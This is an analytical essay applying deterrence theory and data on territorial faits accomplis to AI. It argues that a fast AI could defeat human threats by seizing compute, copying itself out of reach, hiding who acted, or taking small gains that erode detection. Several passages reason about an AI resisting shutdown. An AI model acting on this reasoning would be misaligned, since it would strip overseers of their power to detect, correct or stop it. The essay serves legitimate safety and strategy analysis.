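# Faits accomplis, machine speed and the human deterrence of AI

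## What a fait accompli is and why speed matters to deterrence

A fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact", is a limited gain that one side takes unilaterally, hoping the victim will accept it rather than escalate. Scholars of international conflict use the term when a state occupies a border strip or an island without first demanding it and without wanting a war over it. Such acts complicate deterrence, which works by convincing someone in advance that an act will fail or leave them worse off. If the act is over before the victim can respond, the victim has to decide whether responding still makes sense. The same problem arises with AI systems that act faster than people can notice and respond.

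The political scientist Dan Altman uses the theft of a wallet to distinguish a fait accompli from coercion and brute force. Threatening the owner into handing over the wallet is coercion. Beating the owner senseless and then taking it is brute force, which imposes an outcome by disabling or destroying the other side's power to resist. Grabbing the wallet and counting on the owner to decide that its contents aren't worth a fight is a fait accompli. The owner could still give chase, so the theft succeeds only if the owner lets the wallet go.

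*Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas 2022), an interview with a US Army officer about his research, matches each method to a case. Hitler's attack on Poland was brute force, his unopposed entry into Denmark was coercion, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was a fait accompli. Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. Despite its size, the seizure evidently counts as "limited" because Ukraine still existed afterwards, with an army and a choice about how to respond.

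A fait accompli, in Altman's sense, dares the victim to respond, so the victim must still be able to. This excludes total conquest, and it creates the main difficulty for any argument about AI. An AI that disabled humanity's power to respond would be using brute force, and much of the writing on AI catastrophe describes something of that kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares people trying to control a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to small children trying to control an adult. The children's threats would fail because the children are weak, and it would hardly matter whether the threats also came too late.

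Smaller acts fit the concept of a fait accompli better than outright takeover does. If an AI took over a block of computing resources, or copied itself onto machines its developers don't control, people would still have laws, armies and power switches, and would have to decide whether to use them. Research on how states seize territory is relevant to acts like these, but hardly at all to outright takeover.

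The concept has to be stretched somewhat to cover computing power, since Altman and Colas both study military seizures of territory. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, uses the term more widely, for moves that may be gradual or sudden, with or without a threat. One of his examples is Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which he classes as neither gradual nor coercive. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, counts any deliberate change to the status quo that the adversary has not agreed to, even a longer patrol route. An argument about AI needs this wider usage, but the less the thing taken resembles territory, the weaker the evidence from findings about territory becomes.

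### How threats deter

Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025), a think-tank primer, divides deterrence into two main types. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening a penalty afterwards. For example, a chain on a wallet deters theft by denial, and the prospect of prison deters it by punishment.

Punishment does not stop the act it punishes. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to destroy Soviet society in return for a surprise attack. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a hundred million deaths would be useless for stopping that attack. The threat could work only if Soviet leaders expected the destruction beforehand. They had to have something to lose, know which conduct would bring the harm, and believe that restraint would spare them. Schelling adds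 that a driver who threatens a collision to get his way on the road will not succeed against an unmanned vehicle.

Deterrence then depends on credibility, the degree to which the threatened party believes that a threat can and will be carried out. Credibility is hard to establish because carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it. The lecture notes *Credible commitments* add that a threat hurts its maker only when it fails to influence the opponent. Making a threat is therefore easy, but once the opponent has acted, the threatener has a strong reason to avoid carrying it out.

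In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recommends closing off that way out in advance. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who advances must expect a battle. The Western garrison in Berlin worked in a similar way. Its 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, could not have beaten the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it nearly impossible for Washington to stay out. Strategists call such a force a tripwire, which is a small force or device meant to trigger a larger response if it is attacked.

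Schelling uses a phrase from accident law to explain why this helps. Before a crash, there is often a period when only one driver can still prevent it, and that driver has the "last clear chance". When both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that has arranged matters so that the other has the last clear chance and must give way.

### Who has to escalate

A fait accompli turns this advantage against the defender. Schelling retells a story about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who often said that Berlin was not worth a war. Someone replied that it was not worth a war to him either. Khrushchev agreed, but answered that it was the Western powers who would have to send troops across a border. Both sides feared war equally, and the side that had to move next was likely to let the matter drop. Maass quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, two scholars of international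 crises, who write that after the seizure "the former defender is now the potential challenger". Jackson cites Oran Young's description of the fait accompli as an initiative that forces the opponent to initiate.

The victim must also switch from deterrence to compellence, which means using threats to make someone change the status quo, here by giving up what they have taken. Schelling thinks this is generally harder. A driver who parks across a road only has to sit there, while whoever wants the car moved must take action, set a deadline, and persuade the driver that a second demand won't follow the first. They must also say how far the car has to go, which makes the demand much more complicated than telling the driver to stop where they are.

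Speed matters because it determines which side must choose whether to risk a clash. Schelling argues that a protester lying in front of a bulldozer makes a credible threat if the bulldozer can stop more quickly than the protester can get out of the way. Defenders can also use speed in this way. American troops landed in Lebanon in 1958 before any Soviet move was under way, which left Moscow to decide whether to intervene and risk a direct clash with them.

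For a defender who is not there first, the best time to respond is while the seizure is still going on. Colas reports, from Altman's research, that a vigorous military response at that stage is often enough to make a fait accompli fail. The human decision cycle is the time people need to notice an act, attribute it, decide on a response and carry it out. An actor that finishes in less time than this operates at machine speed, and the defender cannot respond before the seizure is over.

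### The argument about AI

Put together, these points give an argument that human threats might fail to deter an AI:

1. A threat deters only if the threatened party expects a response that will come and will matter.
2. An actor can complete some gains before any response begins.
3. An AI could do so at machine speed, finishing within the human decision cycle.
4. The result could be irreversible, either because people could not undo it or because undoing it would cost more than they would be willing to pay.
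5. Therefore the human threat to respond would not deter the AI.

Writers on deterrence generally accept the opening premise, with the caveat that a response need not be certain. How likely it has to be depends on what the taker stands to gain and lose. There is also little doubt that states complete gains before their victims respond, since they have taken land this way far more often than through threats. The claims about AI speed and irreversibility are empirical and will be true of only some systems and some acts.

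Even if every premise holds, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because punishment always comes after the act. A burglar who is in and out of a house in three minutes may still fear arrest the following week, and nuclear retaliation was supposed to deter even though it could only come after the attack. Machine speed directly defeats the part of denial that relies on someone stepping in during the act. The threat of punishment can still deter a very fast act if the victim knows whom to punish, still has the means and still wants to use them. The argument works only if at least one of those conditions fails.

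### Three ways a completed act can defeat a threat

Deterrence may fail because nobody knows who carried out an attack. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that an aggressor is deterred only if it expects to be caught. Satellites that detect launches and forensic analysis of nuclear material make it very unlikely that a nuclear attacker would stay anonymous. They worry that AI could help produce weapons that are much harder to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or biological agents that take effect long after release, and could flood an investigation with disinformation. They have human attackers in mind, but if the attacker were itself an AI, investigators would presumably have to work out which system or copy had acted, and whether a person had told it to.

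Alternatively, people know who did it but lack a surviving response, meaning a way to retaliate that still works after the other side has acted. Strategists would want this kind of response most. Generous and colleagues argue that once an uncontrolled AI can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could just pull the plug on a superintelligence, since it could spread copies of itself through the internet or talk people into leaving it on. It is much less clear how far this applies to weaker systems, since any copy needs hardware to run on and people can look for that hardware.

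A response may also still work but no longer be worth making. In Maass's model, the victim accepts the loss when retaliating would lose it more than the present and future influence it could expect to save. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, might divert a tenth of a data centre's processors to its own purposes. If the only sure way to get them back is to shut down the whole site for a week, the operators may decide to live with the loss, even though they know what happened and are able to respond. An agent that predicted this would have little to fear from the threat of a shutdown. As in the wallet example, the victim could respond but chooses not to, and this is the only one of these failures that matches the classic fait accompli.

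Speed matters differently in each case. An untraceable act prevents punishment because it is hidden, and a slow poison may be harder to trace than a fast one. When an act destroys the means of retaliation, speed can be decisive, because with a few more hours people might have protected or used those means. If such an act went far enough, it would be brute force. In the data-centre case, speed gets the agent past the stage when the operators could have interrupted it with little loss, and leaves them only the option that involves heavy loss.

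All of this assumes that the AI has something to lose and takes threats into account. Generous and colleagues doubt it. They think a highly capable, self-preserving AI outside human control is unlikely to weigh losses in the way deterrence requires. If they are right, the threat was ineffective from the start, whatever the AI's speed. But a self-preserving AI would seem to have at least its own survival to lose. Rendall and colleagues argue that being switched off would frustrate almost any aim a superintelligence might have, so shutdown would be a loss for it whether or not it can feel pain or fear. On that view, an AI with goals is a better target for threats than Schelling's unmanned vehicle, provided that people can still carry the threats out.

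A threat influences behaviour only if good behaviour brings safety, and a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of the people responsible for it) may expect people to shut it down whatever it does. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible trap in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects to be shut down, and both have an incentive to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. Schelling had noticed that, among states, an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner.

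### When limited gains add up

The line between a fait accompli and brute force is clear for a single act but much less clear for a series. Schelling calls such a series salami tactics and gives the example of a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades a little, and is soon nearly out of sight, though no single step seemed worth an argument. Maass's definition includes the prospect of repetition. Each slice is too small to be worth the effort of reversing it, and the slices accumulate.

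An AI's limited gains might be some extra computing time, another password or another copy of itself. Unlike strips of land, these gains could also give the AI control over the means by which people would detect and stop its next act. A series of them could then leave people as unable to respond as brute force would have. The model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is organised in a similar way. It starts with humans who can impose credible sanctions on a superintelligence and then weakens their position step by step.

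Salami tactics sometimes fail, though. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union tried them in Cuba and misjudged how much the United States would tolerate, and Maass warns that frequent or brazen seizures make the taker look like a threat worth serious sacrifice to stop. A series of seizures also takes longer than a single one, and even if an AI completes each very quickly, any pause between them gives people time to notice what it has done.

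## Formal models of surprise seizure and late response

Before a state seizes something, it has to guess whether the victim will accept the loss. Political scientists have built mathematical models of that guess and of the victim's later choice. The models concern states and territory, but they contain so little detail about either that much of the reasoning applies to any two parties who can take things from each other and retaliate. They show what rational parties would do under given assumptions, but not how often anyone actually does it.

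### Fearon's bargaining model

War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would do better to agree to its eventual settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

In Fearon's basic example, two players have $100 to divide, and either can go to war over it. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Neither would accept less than $30, so both prefer any split between $31 and $69 to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, player A wins a war with probability p, and war costs the players c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, both prefer any division that gives A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to war.

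Fearon then lets A present B with a fait accompli. A picks a new division and puts it into effect, and B can only acquiesce or go to war to reverse it. If A knows B's costs and chances of winning, it takes the most B will tolerate, which is p + c<sub>B</sub>. In the example, A takes $70 and leaves B with $30, which is what B would expect from a war, so B acquiesces. The more costly war is for B, the more A can take.

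War becomes possible when A is unsure of B's costs. To extend the example, suppose a war might cost B either $20 or $5. If it would cost $5, B expects $45 from fighting and will not tolerate A taking more than $55. A can therefore take $55 safely. If A takes $70 instead, B will fight if its costs are low, and A expects only $30 from a war. Taking $70 is better for A on average if A thinks the chance that B's costs are high is above 62.5%, so A might rationally accept a risk of war of more than one in three. Fearon proves more generally that A's best grab carries some risk of war unless A's own costs of war are too large.

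In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call this a risk-reward trade-off. They quote the historian Geoffrey Blainey on rulers who misjudged it, such as Frederick the Great, who apparently expected no war when he invaded Austrian Silesia in 1740 but had to fight a hard one.

B would like to warn A off, but B has the same reason to sound determined whether or not it would fight. A therefore learns nothing from a warning that B could give just as easily if it were bluffing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon argues that a credible signal must involve a burden or risk that a less determined state might be unwilling to accept, as mobilising troops does.

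The model unrealistically limits B to acquiescing or fighting an all-or-nothing war. The operators of a data centre could cancel a password or disconnect a few machines before they considered shutting down the site. Such less drastic responses, if they work, reduce what a taker can get away with.

### Why seize when you could ask?

In Fearon's model, A has no chance to negotiate first and loses nothing by the act of seizing. Ahmer Tarar changed both features in *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016). Hastey's doctoral thesis, *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2020), builds on Tarar's model and describes it as a dispute between a satisfied state and a dissatisfied state over something divisible. The dissatisfied state can either open negotiations or seize a portion. If it seizes, the satisfied state decides whether to accept the loss or fight. The balance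 of power stays the same throughout.

A state that seizes land has to move troops and suffers diplomatic damage even when nobody fights back. This makes a seizure puzzling in the same way as war, because both sides should prefer a deal. Say a challenger could take land worth 10 but would lose 3 in doing so, for a net gain of 7. If the defender simply handed over land worth 8, the challenger would do better than by seizing, and the defender would keep land worth 2 that it would otherwise have lost.

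Tarar offers two explanations for why the two sides may not reach a deal. The first is that the defender doesn't know what seizing the land would cost the challenger. Asking won't help, since every challenger has reason to claim that its cost is low. Suppose the land is worth 10 and the cost is either 1 or 6, so that the challenger would settle for a little over 9 or a little over 4. The larger offer always prevents a seizure. The smaller one saves the defender 5 if the cost is high, but a challenger with a low cost will turn it down and seize the land, and the defender then loses 10 instead of 9. If the defender thinks the chance of a high cost is above one in six, it does better on average with the smaller offer, even though that risks a seizure. People negotiating with an AI might face an especially bad version of this problem, since they could easily misjudge what it would cost the AI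 to take what it wants.

The second explanation is surprise. A challenger that opens negotiations reveals what it wants, and the defender can use the time to reinforce. The defender might promise not to, but it has a strong incentive to break that promise once talks begin. This is a commitment problem: a deal would suit both sides, but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Jackson, in War on the Rocks, also reads Tarar as tracing the fait accompli to a commitment problem. Under this explanation, the challenger may seize the land even if both sides know each other's costs.

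Fearon's article calculates how large the advantage of a surprise attack must be to rule out a peaceful settlement. He compares the two sides to gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Let p<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and p<sub>s</sub> its chance if it strikes second. No peaceful division is stable if p<sub>f</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> is greater than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. In the $100 game, suppose A wins 80% of the time when it attacks first and 30% of the time when B does. A then needs at least $60 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least $50, which together exceed the $100 available.

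Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often so large that one side would attack however the dispute was settled. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he finds none who believed this. They had, after all, lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve. His doubt is less reassuring about an AI that acts at machine speed, because there has been no long period of peace with that technology to serve as evidence.

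A challenger that relies on surprise also has a reason not to explain its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan might have won concessions by showing Russia why it was stronger than it looked, but a state that explains how it plans to win makes the plan less likely to work. Japan's attack started a major war, so it was not a fait accompli, but a challenger planning a limited seizure has the same reason to keep quiet.

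If both sides try to seize territory before the other does, they can end up fighting even if neither wants a war. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the Ohio valley in the 1750s, where the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts to claim disputed land. Local commanders clashed, and neither government felt able to back down.

### Shifting power

Hastey's own model lets the balance of power change. A rising state and a declining state divide a territory over many rounds, and war ends the game. The rising state's chance of winning a war goes up by a fixed amount each round until the shift in power ends. In each round, the declining state moves first and either attacks or offers a division. The rising state can accept the offer, attack, or seize a share at a cost above zero but below that of war. After a seizure, the declining state either attacks or accepts the new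 division, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

A simplified calculation that ignores future rounds shows why this encourages seizure. Suppose the rising state holds 30% of the territory and has a 20% chance of winning a war, in which the declining state would suffer losses equivalent to 10% of the territory. By Fearon's formula, the declining state would tolerate a rival share of up to 30%, so the rising state cannot take more without provoking war. A few rounds later, the rising state's chance of winning is 30%, and the declining state would tolerate a rival share of up to 40%. If seizing territory brings the rising state losses equivalent to 8%, taking another 10% leaves it with a net gain of 2%. War would bring it losses equivalent to 20%, so fighting would not beat keeping its original share until its chance of winning passed 50%.

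Seizure therefore becomes attractive well before war does, and well before the two sides are equally strong. Hastey similarly concludes from his full model that any shift in power can trigger a fait accompli if the losses from seizing are small enough. This conflicts with power transition theory, which predicts that rising states will challenge declining ones only when they approach parity.

The declining state can sometimes avoid a seizure by giving up a little land first. In the calculation above, it could hand over slightly more than 2%, which is the rising state's entire net gain from seizing. But if it expects larger losses in later rounds, it may decide to fight while it is still strong. In Fearon's version of this problem, A's chance of winning rises from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>, and both sides multiply the value of anything they receive one period later by δ, which is less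 than 1. B attacks early if δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> is greater than c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)². B goes to war because it would otherwise have to accept a bad settlement later, since A cannot commit itself to modest demands once it is stronger. Hastey argues that the option of seizure makes such preventive wars more likely, because it lowers the value of continued bargaining for the declining state.

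Hastey applies the model to China. In the South China Sea, incidents of conflict involving China rose from about three a year in the early 2000s to about twenty a year by 2009, and China later built artificial islands and turned them into military installations. It did not try to seize the islands it disputes with Japan in the East China Sea, where Hastey thinks it expected worse consequences. Both outcomes fit the model, but they were public before he wrote the thesis, so they illustrate his theory more than they test it.

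In Hastey's model, power shifts regardless of who holds the territory. Baliga and Sjöström also consider resources that make their holder stronger. They describe Ethelred's trap, named after the English king who paid off Danish invaders, in which each payment makes the next demand harder to resist. Computing power could work like this for an AI. The trap can be escaped in some models they cite, where a series of short-term deals avoids war if the stronger side can keep each deal for a while and its power grows gradually with its wealth.

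### A threshold for punishment

In all of these models, the victim knows who took what and can fight back. A late response may fail because the victim lacks that knowledge or that ability. The following calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, allows for both kinds of failure.

Suppose a challenger gains g if its act stands. If the defender punishes the act, the challenger forfeits the gain and loses a further c. Doing nothing is worth 0. If q is the chance of punishment, the act is worth on average:

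(1 − q)g − qc

This is negative, and the threat deters the challenger, when q is greater than g/(g + c). With g = 10 and c = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2, so a penalty four times as large as the prize deters if the challenger thinks the chance of receiving it is greater than one in five. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) has a similar threshold for an attacker facing an alliance whose decision rules fix its response in advance. There too, a larger penalty widens the range of cases in which deterrence works.

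The chance of punishment is the product of three others:

1. the chance that the defender detects the act and attributes it to the right party
2. the chance that the response still works, given that the defender knows whom to punish
3. the chance that the defender still wants to respond, given that it knows whom to punish and has a response that works

Suppose these probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Their product is 0.324, which is above the threshold, so the threat deters even though the defender would probably choose not to respond. If the act damages the means of response and cuts the second probability to 0.4, the product falls to 0.144 and deterrence fails. The table shows two other ways deterrence can fail.

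| What the act does | Detected and attributed | Response works | Defender wants to respond | Chance of punishment | Average value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all three chances as they were | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.324 | −6.2 |
| Damages the means of response | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.144 | +2.8 |
| Conceals who did it | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.144 | +2.8 |
| Makes responding more costly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 | +1.9 |

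The numbers are invented, and deterrence depends on the challenger's own estimates of them. Even excellent forensic tools give the defender no deterrent benefit if the challenger thinks they don't work. Setting the value of doing nothing at 0 also assumes that restraint is safe. A challenger that expects to be shut down anyway has less to lose by acting, so the threshold for deterring it is higher.

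The defender's willingness to respond is probably the hardest of the three for a challenger to estimate. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a defender who decides whether to fight only after an attack, and who alone knows how much they value the disputed object. The National Interest's *South China Sea* argues that whether a state responds to a seizure at once or waits depends on how valuable the territory is and how visible its loss is. If an AI took some spare computing capacity, the loss would be modest and few people could see it. Altman warns in slides for the research firm NSI (2018) that a credible deterrent against brute force is not necessarily credible against faits accomplis. A defender that would certainly respond to an attempt to destroy it may be quite unlikely to respond to a small theft.

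A harsher penalty can make up for a lower chance of punishment. With a 0.144 chance of punishment, the threat would deter again if the penalty c rose from 40 to about 60. But imposing a harsh penalty often harms the defender too, and a challenger that knows this may conclude that the defender is less likely to go through with it. If doubling the penalty halves the chance that the defender imposes it, the expected penalty stays the same.

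If the act is irreversible, the challenger keeps g even when the defender punishes it, and the threat deters if q is greater than g/c. With the same numbers, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25, still below the original chance of 0.324. An irreversible gain is harder to deter, but people who cannot recover what they lost may still be able to impose a loss that outweighs the challenger's gain.

### Interrupting and punishing

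Interruption has a deadline and punishment doesn't. To interrupt an act, the defender has to detect it, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the act is complete:

detection time + decision time + action time < duration of the act

Suppose operators need five minutes to notice that something is wrong, thirty to decide what to do and ten to disconnect the machines. They can interrupt a data theft that takes an hour, but not one that takes forty minutes. If an AI can already finish within those 45 minutes, acting faster does not make it harder to interrupt, even if it cuts the theft to two seconds. Halving the decision time helps the operators only if it brings their total response time below the duration of the act. Automatic safeguards are attractive because they need no human decision and so avoid most of this delay.

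Interruption is a form of denial, and denial deters because failed attempts leave the challenger worse off. If each attempt involves a loss of 2, whether or not it succeeds, and success is worth 10, the chance of failure has to exceed 80% before trying stops being worthwhile. If attempts involve no loss, even a 99% chance of failure gives the challenger no reason to stop trying. Repeatable attempts that involve little loss are therefore very hard to deter by interruption alone. Punishment can help by adding a loss to every attempt the defender detects, including the ones that fail.

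The threshold for punishment doesn't compare the challenger's speed with the defender's. Even if the defender takes a week to find out who was responsible and another month to decide on a penalty, the challenger may still expect to lose by acting. A challenger that cares less about the future would give less weight to a late penalty. But this effect depends on how long the defender takes to respond, and finishing in two seconds instead of forty minutes doesn't increase that delay.

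Speed directly defeats denial that depends on human intervention. It can defeat punishment only by making detection, attribution or willingness to respond less likely. Its effect on detection and attribution is uncertain, because a very fast act may be over before anyone is watching but can still leave records. It more clearly reduces willingness to respond, because often only the more burdensome responses remain once the act is complete.

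Speed does the most damage when an AI targets its developers' ability to respond, as when it copies itself out of their reach before they can stop it. If an AI stole something just as quickly but left the off switch working, the developers would lose what was stolen but could still punish the AI.

In a set of slides, Altman advises states facing faits accomplis to focus on deterrence and reversal rather than defence. This fits the distinction between interrupting and punishing, at least where the defender is too slow to stop the act. The advice is poor for acts that would leave the defender without the means to respond.

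### Why a late nuclear response can deter

Nuclear retaliation is the best-known example of a late response that can still deter. A state that cannot stop incoming missiles can deter an attack if enough of its own weapons would survive, such as those on submarines at sea. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, and it is one kind of surviving response. The attacker may finish its strike in half an hour, but retaliation the next day would be just as dangerous to its cities.

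*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), expresses this logic in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's arsenal before it can retaliate, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation and I a cost the attacker pays either way. The attacker breaks even when:

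V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the victim is worthwhile when success is worth more than about 12. At a 50% chance, success must be worth more than 102, and at 10%, more than 910. As the chance of disarming the victim approaches zero, no realistic prize is large enough. When I is zero, the threshold is the same as before, with 1 − π as the chance of punishment. It does not depend on the time between the attack and the retaliation.

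In the formula, a victim who can retaliate always does. But a surviving arsenal secures only the second of the three chances, that the victim is able to retaliate. Governments have to make their willingness to retaliate credible by other means, such as tripwires or responses fixed in advance.

A government that knows its weapons will survive can also wait to find out whether an attack is real and who launched it. Baliga and Sjöström point out that when the side that strikes first has an advantage, the other may have to respond as quickly as possible, with no time to clear up a misunderstanding, so a faulty warning system could start a war. For people facing a faster opponent, a response that will still be available after a delay may therefore be worth more than a somewhat quicker one that must be used immediately.

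*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts the nuclear case with the AGI race, where it assumes no second strike is possible. In its model, the first developer to build an AGI that serves its interests gains complete dominance over its rival in every domain. This assumption effectively sets the second chance to zero, so the collapse of deterrence follows almost automatically. The formula cannot establish whether any real AI would give its owner, or itself, such a complete advantage.

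## Data on how states have taken territory since 1918

Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only thirteen publicly declared threats that led a state to hand over territory. Scholars had paid little attention to the fait accompli, in which a state seizes land instead of asking for it. Altman argues that his finding matters for well-known theories of war that assume states bargain through threats during a crisis.

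The counts are good evidence that states often gain territory before anyone stops them, but much weaker evidence that threats fail to deter, because the data leave out seizures that threats prevented.

### What Altman counted

In Altman's data, a land grab is a military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the intention of keeping it. A coerced cession is territory that a state hands over in response to an explicit threat of force. These definitions exclude cross-border raids by troops who intend to leave, and treaties that cede land without such a threat.

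Altman leaves out attempts to conquer whole states, which he treats as brute force. In later slides, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), he gives Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as an example. He classes Germany's 1938 acquisition of the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, as coercion. Leaving out attempts on whole states is practical because researchers can see how much land a state tried to take more easily than what its leaders intended. But this rule only roughly separates faits accomplis from brute force, since a state could set out to destroy its neighbour's army and still want only one province.

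Counting only publicly declared threats probably makes coercion look rarer than it was. An ambassador can deliver a threat in private, and a weak state may give up land because everyone knows what will happen if it refuses. Troops on another state's territory are harder to overlook. Still, Altman would have had to miss about a hundred coerced cessions for them to be as common as faits accomplis.

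The total of 112 also includes some seizures by the victims. If one state takes a hill and the other immediately sends troops to take it back, Altman records two land grabs. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* (2018), 28 of the 112 were retaliatory, which leaves 84 initial seizures.

The accepted manuscript of the article, which circulated before publication, has slightly lower totals:

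| Version | Years | All land grabs | Retaliatory | Initial | Coerced cessions | Initial seizures per cession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted manuscript | 1918–2015 | 105 | 28 | 77 | 12 | 6.4 |
| Published article | 1918–2016 | 112 | 28 | 84 | 13 | 6.5 |

The most recent case in the published article is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, so the seven additional land grabs must all date from 2014 or earlier. The extra year therefore doesn't explain them, and Altman presumably found new cases or reclassified old ones. The main comparison hardly changes, but listing every small seizure in a century is evidently hard even for a specialist.

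### Before and after 1945

Coerced cessions of territory were more common before 1945. The National Interest reports that the published article has 82 land grabs but only two coerced cessions from 1945 onwards. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 30 land grabs and eleven coerced cessions for 1918 to 1944. The ratio of land grabs to coerced cessions therefore rose from under three to one in the earlier period to 41 to one in the later period.

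The yearly rate of land grabs has barely changed, although The National Interest concludes that faits accomplis are on the rise. States carried out about 1.1 land grabs a year both before and after 1945, while coerced cessions fell from about one every two and a half years to one every 36 years. Land grabs became the dominant method because coercion nearly vanished. The number of states has also roughly tripled since the 1920s, so the average state now seizes land less often than it did then.

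Colas, citing Altman's research, gives a lower figure of 65 limited seizures since 1945. Excluding retaliatory seizures would explain much of the gap between 65 and 82, though Colas may have used a different version of the data.

### War and possession after a seizure

Most challengers avoided war. In the accepted manuscript, 28 of the 77 initial seizures led to war, or 36%. (These 28 wars are not the same as the 28 retaliatory seizures. A victim can retake a hill without starting a war, or start a war without retaking anything.)

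The risk of war varied greatly with the kind of territory. Altman's slides list 36 seizures of islands since 1918, or 28 without repeats, and only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 provoked a war. No outside power fired a shot to defend any of the victims. If Altman defined war the same way in the slides and the manuscript, excluding islands leaves roughly 50 initial seizures and 27 wars. A state that seized mainland territory therefore faced about an even chance of war, compared with about one in thirty for an island.

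Keeping the territory was harder than avoiding war. In the manuscript, the state that seized the land still held it at the end of the dispute in 52 of the 105 cases. Those cases include retaliation, so this rate of about half isn't the success rate of a challenger who moves first. If one state seized a ridge on Monday and the other retook it on Wednesday and kept it, Altman's data would contain two land grabs, one of them successful, even though the original challenger ended up with nothing.

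These totals put the success rate for initial seizures between 31% and 68%. The rate would be 31% (24 of 77) if all 28 retaliatory seizures succeeded, and 68% (52 of 77) if they all failed. Anywhere in that range, challengers who moved first had a substantial chance of keeping what they took and a substantial chance of failing.

All twelve coerced cessions in the manuscript lasted until the end of the dispute. This doesn't show that threats work better than seizures, because the data leave out the threats that failed. A threat is counted only if the victim gives up the land, while a seizure is counted as soon as troops take the territory, even if the victim soon drives them out. The high rate does suggest that states rarely took back at once what they had just agreed to hand over. The gains were not always permanent, however, and Germany lost the Sudetenland in 1945.

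### Why threats so rarely yield territory

A state that demands land must convince the victim that it would go to war if refused. Such a threat is hard to believe when the piece of land is small, because the challenger would probably lose more in the war than the land is worth. Altman notes in his slides that a fait accompli avoids this difficulty, since a challenger doesn't need credibility to make the gain. It can send in its troops. Credibility becomes useful afterwards, when the victim is deciding whether the challenger would fight to keep what it has taken.

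A demand would also give up the advantage of surprise that Tarar's model describes. Altman says that faits accomplis often exploit surprise. His example is the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where garrisons sometimes evacuate during severe weather and China could occupy an empty island without firing a shot.

The victim has its own reasons to refuse a demand. As Schelling noted, it may fear that another will follow. A government that signs away territory has also visibly chosen to lose it, whereas one that finds foreign troops on a distant island can blame the foreigners and protest without doing much else. The loss may be the same, but many leaders would probably find a seizure easier to survive politically.

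All these explanations assume that states tried coercion and found it hard. States may instead have made few demands because seizing territory was easier. Thirteen cessions could have come from twenty threats, which would make coercion very effective, or from three hundred, which would make it nearly useless. Altman's comparison counts gains but not attempts to coerce, so it can't show how often coercion worked.

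An AI with hostile aims might have even more reason than a state to avoid making demands. A state that threatens its neighbour still has its army if the neighbour refuses. An AI that threatened its developers while they could still switch it off would reveal its hostility, and they might do so before it had gained anything. Quietly taking a little computing power would be less risky, at least if nobody was likely to notice.

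### Smaller and emptier targets

Many scholars think that conquest declined sharply after 1945 and had almost stopped by 1975. They attribute much of this decline to a territorial integrity norm, a shared rule that states should not change borders by force. Altman (2020) disputes this history in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*. Using more comprehensive data on conquest attempts, he finds that states largely stopped trying to conquer whole states but kept trying to take parts of them far more often than earlier researchers had recognised.

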